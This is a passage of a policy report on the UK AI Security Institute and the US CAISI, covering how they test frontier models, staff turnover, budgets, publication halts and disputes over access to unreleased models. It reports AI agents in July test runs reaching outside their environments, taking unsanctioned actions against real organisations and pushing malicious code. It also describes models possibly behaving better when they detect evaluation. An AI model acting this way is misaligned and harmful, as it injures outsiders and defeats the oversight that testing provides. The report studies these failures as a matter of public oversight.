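This matters when a new model appears to be an improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. A critical essay on Astra's system card, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, similarly argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning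 sign. It is hard to rule out either improved training or awareness of testing from test results alone. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A model monitored in real use has less reason to suspect a test, but the first bad result may be a real incident.

### Whether practice helped in July

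The July runs can be read as a success for experienced testers. A body that had never built a cyber range would not have been comparing two, and might not have seen the behaviour until much later. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and quickly found the malicious code. All the runs were over within an hour. Staff then reviewed all of them, with automated scanning and by hand, and used what they learned to assess Astra. Much of this depended on tools and skills from earlier work.

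But the security team raised the alert, not the people running the evaluation. It noticed unusual outgoing traffic through general monitoring, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. A well-run organisation with no experience of testing AI might have noticed the same thing. Simon Willison, a software developer, began his note on the incident with "It happened again". Other evaluations had already gone wrong that year, including the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

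The evidence suggests that UK AISI's routines had fallen behind the models. The institute admits this about internet access, and its own earlier alert had involved an unsolvable task and an agent reaching outside its environment. Experience may even have contributed to the lapse, since the institute had previously judged the same arrangement acceptable. Practice did improve the response, especially how quickly staff worked out what had happened and tested another model for it.

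More familiarity with the models might not have prevented the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably know their own models better than any government tester does, yet agents also reached outside organisations during the companies' own evaluations. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, but outsiders cannot check this. UK AISI says it can scale up its methods for finding failures that resemble earlier ones, but it calls the detection of new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

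The institute is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Finding earlier cases would mean that the institute's testers had been overlooking the problem for some time, while finding none in a thorough audit would strengthen the claim that the behaviour was new in July. No post listed on UK AISI's website by 26 October was about the audit's results.

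## Staff turnover and the loss of knowledge

UK AISI's audit of its past evaluations will probably go faster if the people who ran them still work there. A transcript records what an agent did, but often not why a tester chose a particular setup or which odd result a colleague decided to ignore. Economists call the loss of such knowledge organisational forgetting. It can happen even if no individual forgets anything, because people take what they know with them when they leave. The organisation then has to relearn things it once did well.

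### The standard model

Researchers usually describe organisational forgetting with one equation:

K(t) = r K(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience in month *t*, q(t) is the new experience gained that month, and *r* is the retention rate, the share of the stock that remains from one month to the next. If *r* is 1, the organisation's stock is the sum of all the experience it has gained. If *r* is lower, last month's work counts for more than work from two years ago.

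Suppose the organisation gains the same amount *q* every month. Its stock grows until the monthly loss, (1 − r)K, equals the monthly gain, and then settles at

K = q / (1 − r).

If the organisation stops working altogether, it retains a share r^*n* of its experience after *n* months. The last column of the table shows the level at which experience would settle at UK AISI's pace of roughly 1.25 models a month, counting each model tested as one unit.

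| Monthly retention rate | Share left after a year without testing | Time to lose half | Long-run stock, in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 2.4 months | 5 |
| 0.85 | 14% | 4.3 months | 8 |
| 0.95 | 54% | 13.5 months | 25 |
| 0.96 | 61% | 17 months | 31 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 69 months | 125 |

If the institute kept 75% of its testing experience each month, it would never have more than the equivalent of five fresh tests. If it kept 95%, the limit would be 25. Halving the monthly loss from 5% to 2.5% would raise the limit to 50, the same long-run gain as testing twice as many models. Keeping staff may therefore be a cheaper way to build experience than running more tests.

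In the model, short interruptions also do little damage. Even if UK AISI had stopped all work during its 17 days without new American models in September 2026, it would have lost only about 3% of its experience at a monthly retention rate of 0.95.

### Shipyards, aircraft and ambulances

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this equation in 1990, in a study of American shipbuilding during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by the blogger kingcnut, quotes a passage by Hidalgo that gives their estimate as a loss of 15% to 25% a month. The often-cited rate of 0.75 corresponds to a 25% loss, the fastest in that range.

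Earlier estimates of how quickly the Liberty shipyards lost their experience are probably too pessimistic. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to control for differences in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the true rate might be zero. Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave a shipyard with between 48% and 69% of its experience after an idle year.

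The best-known evidence from aircraft production comes from *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000), which uses Lockheed's labour records for the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The hours needed per plane fell to about a sixth of the first plane's by the 112th, as an ordinary learning curve would predict, and then rose again. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Lockheed often could not rehire the workers it had laid off. Allowing for forgetting removed more than three-quarters of the ordinary learning curve's error.

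In the working-paper version of the study, Benkard estimates a monthly retention rate of 0.96, which would leave 61% of the company's experience after a year. The rate of 0.95 that people sometimes use for illustration would leave 54%.

Lockheed could also lose experience when workers changed jobs within the company. Under a union agreement, the company had to fill vacancies from within where possible, and senior workers facing layoffs could take the jobs of junior ones. A single opening could set off as many as ten job changes, and each person who moved had to learn new work. A testing institute has the same problem on a smaller scale when it promotes its best tester to management.

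Lockheed's experience also did not fully carry over to new versions of the plane. Benkard's estimates imply that the original L-1011 and a later, shorter version shared about 70% of production tasks. On these figures, a unit of work done on the original plane a year earlier would be worth about 43% (0.61 × 0.70) of a new unit on the shorter version. Benkard regards 70% as an upper limit for what would carry over to a different aircraft.

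When Benkard left the change of version out of his calculations, his estimate of the rate of forgetting was too high. Earlier estimates for the shipyards may be too high for a similar reason, since a yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours even if nobody has forgotten anything.

Other economists doubt that forgetting explains the aircraft data. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem?* describes work by Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who analysed production costs at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They compared costs before and after strikes, during which supervisors and managers fill in for assembly workers on the line. The workers may lose some of their skill during a strike, while managers keep their knowledge of how production works, so the comparison helps separate what individuals forget from what the organisation forgets, and from other kinds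 of disruption.

Ambulance work is closer to what the institutes do, because it depends on the skill of a few trained people. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, developed a method to separate the effects of staff turnover from the decay of workers' skills. They found organisational forgetting at ambulance companies and attributed a sizeable part of it to skill decay. An institute that kept every tester but rarely let them test would therefore lose some of its ability.

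### How far the comparison holds

An aircraft factory's experience can be measured by the hours it takes to build each plane, but a testing institute has no such measure, because testers could become faster while their advice became worse. Nobody has estimated a retention rate for either institute, and the public record doesn't contain enough information to do so.

Factories also repeat nearly the same job. Benkard attributes some of the stability of his results to Lockheed not changing its production process once it was running. The institutes keep changing their methods because the models change, so they may gain little from remembering perfectly how to test a 2024 model. Retained knowledge can even be a liability, as UK AISI's old assumption about internet access was in July.

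In other ways, the institutes should lose less knowledge than a shipyard, because their software and stored results do not leave with staff. Turnover alone would have to be extreme to produce the lowest retention estimates. If knowledge were spread evenly among staff and leavers passed nothing on, a monthly retention rate of 0.75 would mean replacing 97% of the staff within a year. A rate of 0.95 would mean replacing 46%, and annual turnover of 25% would give a rate of about 0.976.

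Knowledge in a small team is spread unevenly. Suppose each employee has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year (an invented rate) and people leave independently. If only one person knows how to get a particular kind of model to use its tools properly, the institute has a 30% chance of losing that knowledge within the year. If two people know, the chance is 9%, and if three know, it is under 3%. UK AISI's practice of limiting each exercise to named staff may leave some lessons with only one or two people.

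The smooth decline in the equation hides this risk. An institute might lose almost nothing for a year and then lose its only specialist in a week. Several people can also leave at once, for example when a new government changes the institute's priorities or when one company hires several colleagues.

### CAISI's changes of leadership

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions departures from CAISI but gives no number, and there appear to be no official figures on how many testers left in 2025 or how long they had served. Leadership changes are much better documented.

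In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director. The White House forced him out four days later, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. According to Tom's Hardware, Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. Specialists at AI companies who are considering a similar move now have to weigh the risk of giving up equity for a government job that could end within days.

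Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him the same month. Fall had managed government science programmes for years, but his career had not been in testing AI models. On 20 July, Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported that he was leaving after three months and that the Commerce Department had given no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cited a department official who said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. If so, his departure was expected, which makes it less alarming, but it was still the second change of director in three months, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* pointed out.

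Arvind Raman, the director of the centre's parent agency, NIST, then took over as acting head. He was assessing candidates for the permanent post in July, but in November the centre still had no permanent director and Raman was running both organisations. By then the White House had also asked some of the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

When Fall left, the centre lost some experience that is hard to replace. During the dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, officials briefed him on the models' technical capabilities and he held meetings with Anthropic and the administration, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Few others at the centre have probably seen so closely how the government makes an urgent decision about a model. His successor can read any papers that were kept, but they may not show which official's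 objections influenced the decision or which technical points the others misunderstood.

The technical staff seem to have been more stable than the leadership. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in mid-2026, and Transformer described the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Testing also continued through the changes of director. A centre can therefore lose its director without losing as much testing skill, but one that depends heavily on a few senior specialists would suffer badly if one of them left.

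### Continuity at UK AISI

UK AISI has also had three directors, but over a longer period and with less disruption. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, left in autumn 2025 for a more senior post in DSIT, the institute's parent department. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that, according to the institute, his earlier career included "crisis leadership".

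UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont in August 2026 and that Beaumont returned to GCHQ. The change came less than four weeks after the July runs. Both institutes replaced their heads shortly after the most serious events of their year.

Before his appointment, De Zoete had advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce from which the institute grew, and later led its technical research and evaluation teams. An official who has seen every generation of models since 2023 can remember why the institute made its rules.

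Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, has also been the prime minister's AI adviser since August 2025. This gives the institute direct access to the prime minister in an emergency, but it also divides the time of one of its most experienced people, who would be needed in both jobs at once during a crisis.

These are all senior staff, and the people who prompt the models and read the transcripts are harder to track. The institute does not appear to publish their average length of service, the share who leave each year or how many go to AI companies. It describes itself as "like a startup in the government", and Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, praised a team with direct experience at the frontier of AI, who can presumably find work at AI companies easily. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute loses a tenth of its testers each year (a monthly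 retention rate of about 0.99, by the same simple calculation as before) or a third (about 0.97).

Institutes could resolve much of the uncertainty about staff turnover by publishing each year how many technical staff left, how long they had served and what kind of employer they joined. This information would not reveal anything about a company's model.

### Budgets and headcount

Reports differ on the budget gap between CAISI and UK AISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year and UK AISI's at about eight times that, while Transformer wrote that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding.

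CAISI's funding for the year can be given as either $10 million or $15 million. Congress gave it $10 million, and it also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. Transformer's figure of $15 million includes half of the loan. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the British institute's annual budget as about £66 million. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, this is about $88 million, or 8.8 times CAISI's appropriation and 5.9 times its funding with the loan.

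Mint also reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025. This is more than three and a half times the annual figure, so it presumably covers several years. Comparing it with CAISI's annual $10 million would give a misleading ratio of about 32 to 1.

UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. Its budget per employee is up to twice CAISI's if the loan is included. Its salaries are not necessarily twice as high, because the budget also has to cover computing and outside research, for which it has committed more than £15 million in grants.

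With a larger staff, an institute can more easily have two or three people who know each important method, and steady funding helps it keep them. CAISI's loan is a weak basis for permanent jobs because it lasts only two years. In late June 2026, a House committee considered a bill that would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most the House's budget rules then allowed. Even that would be less than a quarter of the British institute's budget. An earlier draft of a different bill had proposed $100 million.

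Transformer found that developers' system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is weak evidence that money and continuity produce better testing, because CAISI may have reported findings that the developers left out.

### What remains when a tester leaves

| Kind of knowledge | Where it is | What a successor has to do |
|---|---|---|
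| Code and test tasks | Shared systems | Learn to run and maintain them |
| Scores, transcripts and reports | Archives | Find them and work out how staff set up each test |
| Elicitation skill | Individual testers | Practise on several models |
| Contacts in companies and government | Individual staff | Get introduced and earn trust |
| Memory of near-misses | Whoever was there | Ask them, or rely on any written account |

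Code such as Inspect survives staff turnover best. If every tester left, a new team could probably run the existing tests within weeks. The team would need longer to learn to recognise when a low score came from a faulty setup, because it would not have seen many faulty setups.

A contact list survives staff turnover too, but it is less useful than the relationships that testers have built with the people on it. A safety manager who has worked with a tester for two years may tell her over the phone that an internal monitor has found something strange. If her replacement called, the company would be more likely to respond through its lawyers. In a crisis that lasts a day, this difference could determine whether the institute learns enough to give any advice.

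Knowledge of near-misses is the easiest to lose because nothing happened that required a report. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment, and a tester might notice and close the gap the same afternoon. A colleague who was there will check for that gap next time. Five years later, someone who never heard about the incident and is trying to speed up a test may see the check as pointless bureaucracy.

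Writing such cases down helps, but the July runs showed that it does not guarantee anyone will act on them. A record works best when a procedure requires someone to consult it, such as a rule that testers must read the last three incident reports before approving internet access.

An institute would keep more knowledge if departing staff overlapped with their successors. If the two test a model together, the newcomer can ask why the experienced tester stopped a run or distrusted a score. CAISI had little opportunity for such an overlap in its leadership in April, when Burns left after four days.

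### Former staff as a reserve

People who leave an institute keep their skills for a while, and some remain easy for the government to reach. Ilott moved to UK AISI's parent department and Beaumont to an agency that works on national security, so a minister could probably contact either within hours. Both would already be used to handling sensitive government information.

Others work outside government. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser on AI risk at UK AISI, is now at the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. In an emergency, someone in his position could give general advice immediately but would probably need new permission to examine a model or read classified evidence. The government would have to arrange that permission during the emergency unless it had already done so.

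Former testers now at AI companies know the most about current models, but they are the hardest to use in a crisis. They have a conflict of interest if the crisis concerns their employer's model, and if it concerns a competitor's, that company may refuse to share anything with them. The treatment of Burns also suggests that the White House may distrust advice from someone with ties to a company it disfavors, even after they have given up their financial stake in it.

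Neither institute appears to have announced a reserve list of former staff with current clearances and agreed rules on conflicts of interest. Such a list would cost little, but the people on it would need regular exercises, because a tester who left two years ago may never have worked with the kind of agent involved in a new incident.

### The partner institute

The UK-US memorandum of understanding of April 2024 also helps preserve knowledge, because it covers shared research as well as joint tests. Transformer reported that in September 2025 the two governments promised to advance the partnership, including by "exchanging talent between the Institutes". If CAISI or its British counterpart lost its specialists in a method, testers at the other institute who had used it could in principle teach it to the replacements.

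The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 shows that the institutes can produce joint work in about a week. That was a favourable case, since the model came from a Chinese company and neither government had a reason to keep the other out. But the memorandum cannot give UK AISI access to an unreleased American model, and an interruption as long as September's would last past the deadline for a decision due within hours or days. According to The Indian Express, Kanishka Narayan said in October that he was confident British testing would continue, but that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

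UK AISI has begun to build similar ties with Australia. An agreement made in May 2026 could lead to staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australian testers could help preserve knowledge of methods and past results, but they would face the same obstacle with an unreleased American model.

Staff exchanges would be most useful if they took place before a crisis. A British tester working at CAISI would know whom to ask and which results to trust, and could explain a finding to colleagues in London within the hour if the American government allowed it. Testers could also share advice across the Atlantic on how to read a transcript or reproduce a known failure, even without access to the model.

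## Changes of mandate, publication and access

Governments decide what an institute may study and publish, so an institute can learn less than before even if it keeps all its testers. In September 2026 the White House also tried to control when the British institute got access to new American models.

### Two changes of name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British institute in February 2025 and limited its work. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes.

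The institute probably lost little experience because of these limits. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle described the new name as a better match for priorities the team had "always focussed on". He had an interest in stressing continuity, but the institute's results support him. Its first published results, from May 2024, covered four areas, including cyber misuse and safeguards, and all four stayed central after the renaming.

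Some of the work expanded. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from, and it later compared Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones. His letter left open the possibility that models themselves, and not just the people misusing them, could be dangerous. The research agenda that techUK (2025) described that May still covered the effects of AI on society.

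The American centre's mandate also turned towards national security, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI adds that private evaluators have begun to move in the same direction. The centre dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, but two people familiar with its work told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under President Biden.

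An institute's tasks, staff and publications are a better guide to what it is learning than its name. The most visible change at the centre was in what it published. Since September 2025 its assessments have mostly concerned Chinese models, and the last American model whose pre-deployment test it described publicly is o1, from December 2024. The gap on American models began six months before the centre was renamed, so the new name cannot have caused it.

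### Wider agreements and fewer publications

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that gave its staff more models to learn from. NIST announced that the commerce secretary had made the centre industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. The agreements allow tests in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. This presumably lets a small centre learn from specialists it does not employ.

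The administration released less of what its testers found while taking more interest in what frontier models could do. That same month, Transformer reported, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three agreements. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Trump also signed his executive order on AI security in June, and a national security memorandum followed four days later. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the two documents as a turn towards caution.

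By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This Associated Press story from November described the halt as still in force.

Two documents seem to contradict a complete halt. CAISI's website lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, though this may have appeared before the halt took effect. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared after the halt took effect, about a week after Moonshot released the model on 16 July. Perhaps the administration exempted reports on Chinese models or those CAISI produced with UK AISI, or perhaps the halt became complete only after July. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the scope of the halt remains unclear.

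The halt probably changed little for American models, because CAISI had not described a pre-deployment test of one since 2024. The loss is greater if the halt also covers Chinese models, because their developers often publish the weights, so another laboratory can run the same model and check CAISI's results.

### The move towards the White House

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, carried a Reuters summary of the report.

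A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him. If so, the White House had a share in running the centre before the halt on publication, starting in about April, when it also removed Burns. The timing makes a link between its role and the halt plausible, but does not show who ordered the halt or why.

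In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may have been a looser version of the October plan or a separate arrangement. Informal reporting is harder for outsiders to follow than a formal transfer, because there may be no document setting out what the White House can ask for or change. Readers of an assessment may not be able to tell whether it reached the White House before the testers finished it.

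### The request to let American agencies test first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

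Early reports described this as a request, though some later ones called it a block. The companies could still have found it hard to refuse. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of Politico's story, describes the companies as having to choose between withholding their models from UK AISI and risking the White House's displeasure.

The senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", Mint reported. UK AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. Both can be true if American agencies went first and finished in time. A US-first rule would then shorten the British testers' access window without eliminating it. If a developer finished a model four weeks before release and American agencies took three of those weeks, UK AISI would have one week, which by its own planning figures is enough for automated tests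 and little else.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is publicly known to have lacked access to. Anthropic offered it only to some American organisations, and wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including international ones, as soon as possible. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be following the request. However, the model came out on 1 September, more than three weeks before the request became public, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation. The request is a likely but unproven reason for UK AISI's lack of access.

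Like Britain, the EU lacked full access. TNW reported that its cybersecurity agency had begun testing Mythos 5 after months of talks but did not have Mythos 5.1. Foreign users had already been cut off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, when Washington temporarily restricted exports. At a hearing on 8 July, Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry, said that the United States had delayed British access to advanced models "in recent weeks". Narayan did not dispute this and replied with a plan to make Britain less dependent on single suppliers.

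On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Narayan announced in a speech that Britain had kept access to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, published by the UK government). He credited talks with the US government and developers, including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change himself, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (NDTV Profit).

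The 17-day interruption runs from Politico's story to the Telegraph's, so it does not measure how long UK AISI went without a particular model. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph's story appeared.

| Model | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | Before release, according to a minister in June |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | None before release; no public confirmation of access since |
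| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test in October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Results published on 1 December |

The only model Narayan named in October was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement alone did not show that UK AISI had received what it had missed. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that the institute was at least testing OpenAI's latest models by December.

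Some doubt that the access will last. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He considers it unserious to base a British AI strategy on UK AISI for more than another two years. Access was restored a few weeks later, which counts against a steady decline, but the government that withdrew it could do so again.

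### What unpublished results and missing models cost

Outsiders can correct errors in a report only if they can read it. Anyone who reads the joint report on o1 can spot its inconsistent score. If an unpublished report contained the same mistake, the official relying on that report would have to find the mistake alone. CAISI's method for placing models on a single scale also involves many choices, such as which tasks to include, and outside statisticians can challenge those choices only if CAISI keeps explaining them.

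Colleagues inside government can do some of this checking, as the TRAINS experts can presumably read results that the public cannot. But they work for the same administration and may share the testers' assumptions. UK AISI's staff are further removed from American politics, so continued exchange with them would be a better substitute for publication, if the White House allows it.

A missing model matters less for estimating a trend than for checking whether a developer has fixed a particular fault. UK AISI's estimate of how fast cyber task lengths were growing changed little when the institute left out any single model. But Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the July runs, and testing its direct successor, Mythos 5.1, before release would have shown UK AISI whether Anthropic had reduced the behaviour. Anthropic or an American agency may know the answer, but British testers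 would have had to accept it without checking it themselves.

Testers who fear displeasure may also report less than they find. The effect on whoever reads their reports can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five has a serious problem, that testers report 90% of these problems, and that they never raise a false alarm. When a report mentions no problem, the chance that the model has one is

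0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If fear reduces the share of problems that testers report from 90% to 50%, the same silence leaves a chance of

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

The risk behind a clean report has more than quadrupled, but a minister or president who doesn't know that the testers are holding back will still assume it is 2.4%. The testers also get no feedback on concerns that nobody writes down, because those concerns can't later be shown to be right or wrong.

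No public evidence shows that anyone at CAISI has softened a finding. Critics quoted by the Associated Press (AP) fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's results to please the technology industry. The AP's two sources asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff.

There is some evidence that UK AISI did not censor itself. It published its results on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in September, the month its access was in doubt. It published its critical investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October, less than two weeks after access returned. An institute anxious to please American companies would have had reason to delay both. Outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, it left out of either publication.

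### The case for closeness and secrecy

An adviser's independence is of limited use if nobody consults the adviser. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part in the administration's most important decisions about models in mid-2026, and no federal official or company is legally required to listen to it. If three of its senior people worked in the White House, they could correct a technical misunderstanding in the meeting where it arose. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

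The British institute gives this argument some support. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and its funding is growing. In October the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years' budget at £66 million a year, but the annual increase depends on how many years the money covers. However, the promise followed months of alarming incidents, which might have led the Treasury to increase funding even without an adviser in Downing Street.

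There are also good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explained how to get a model to design a pathogen would help people who want to make one, and both institutes already withhold such details. A company may be more willing to share a version of its model without safeguards if it knows that the findings will stay classified. Classified tests can also use information about real weapons or vulnerable government systems that public tests must leave out.

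The White House justified testing first by saying that American systems should be secure before partners received the models. This is a serious concern. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Every additional organisation with early access to such a model is another place from which someone could steal it or its findings.

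But allies run much of the same software and need time to repair it too. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses. While an ally waits for a model, it can't use that model to find flaws. Testing at the same time in both countries, under agreed security rules, would meet most of the American concern with less delay for Britain.

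The arguments for closeness do not require an institute to stop publishing. It can brief a leader in private and publish a version without the dangerous details. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had addressed to Andy Burnham the day before. CAISI could do something similar without revealing classified methods, for example by publishing which models it had tested, when, and whether it had reported a serious concern to the developer.

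### Attempts to write the institutes' role into law

The US House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June 2026. The bill would write CAISI's existing duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, or to the departments of State or War. They worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth could conflict with the centre's duty to find problems.

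The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would also license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but they would not have to follow its recommendations. Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the bill by mid-2026. Most Democrats' objections to a clause overriding state AI laws had nearly ended its chances in the current Congress, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

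Neither proposal seems to have taken effect. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

A law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or withhold its funding. It would not by itself restart publication, since the centre would still belong to the executive branch. Congress would have to require the reports explicitly, with an exception for classified material.

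In Britain the debate is about whether to make developers submit their models for testing. Narayan told the Commons on 20 May 2026 that the government relied on UK AISI, a growing private assurance industry and regulation of AI at the point of use. On 8 July he said that legislation could eventually play a part, eWEEK reported. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what duties companies had to report such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

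The government has so far acted on incident reporting rather than testing. In October Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover identifying, reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They would also cover near misses, the kind of experience an organisation loses most easily. Three days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that American developers must report security incidents involving their models. If both governments share the reports they receive, UK AISI and CAISI could learn from many more failures than they see in their own tests.

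A British testing law would be harder to write because, as eWEEK pointed out, Parliament would have to decide whether it applied to a model alone or to an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. This distinction mattered in the July runs, where the agents could act against outsiders only because UK AISI had given them internet access.

Such a law might also fail in the case that prompted concern in September. It would most naturally apply to models that companies offer in Britain, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A developer facing a British duty to share its model and an American request to withhold it could satisfy both by delaying the model's release in Britain.

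## How test findings entered government decisions in 2026

In 2026 the US government restricted frontier models without any law on testing them. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls, which limit which foreigners may receive sensitive technology, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Both decisions concerned models' hacking ability, which the institutes had been measuring for more than two years, so the decisions are a good test of how much officials rely on the institutes.

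### Who receives a finding and who can act on it

The developer can do the most about a finding, because it can change a safeguard, delay a release or withdraw a model. After UK AISI's July runs, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, Anthropic tightened its containment and monitoring. Ticong reports that Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. UK AISI's results may have contributed to the improvement, but Anthropic measured it and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

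Inside government, a finding can go to security agencies, the responsible department or the office of the head of government. Officials in these bodies have different powers in the two countries.

| Who receives the finding | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
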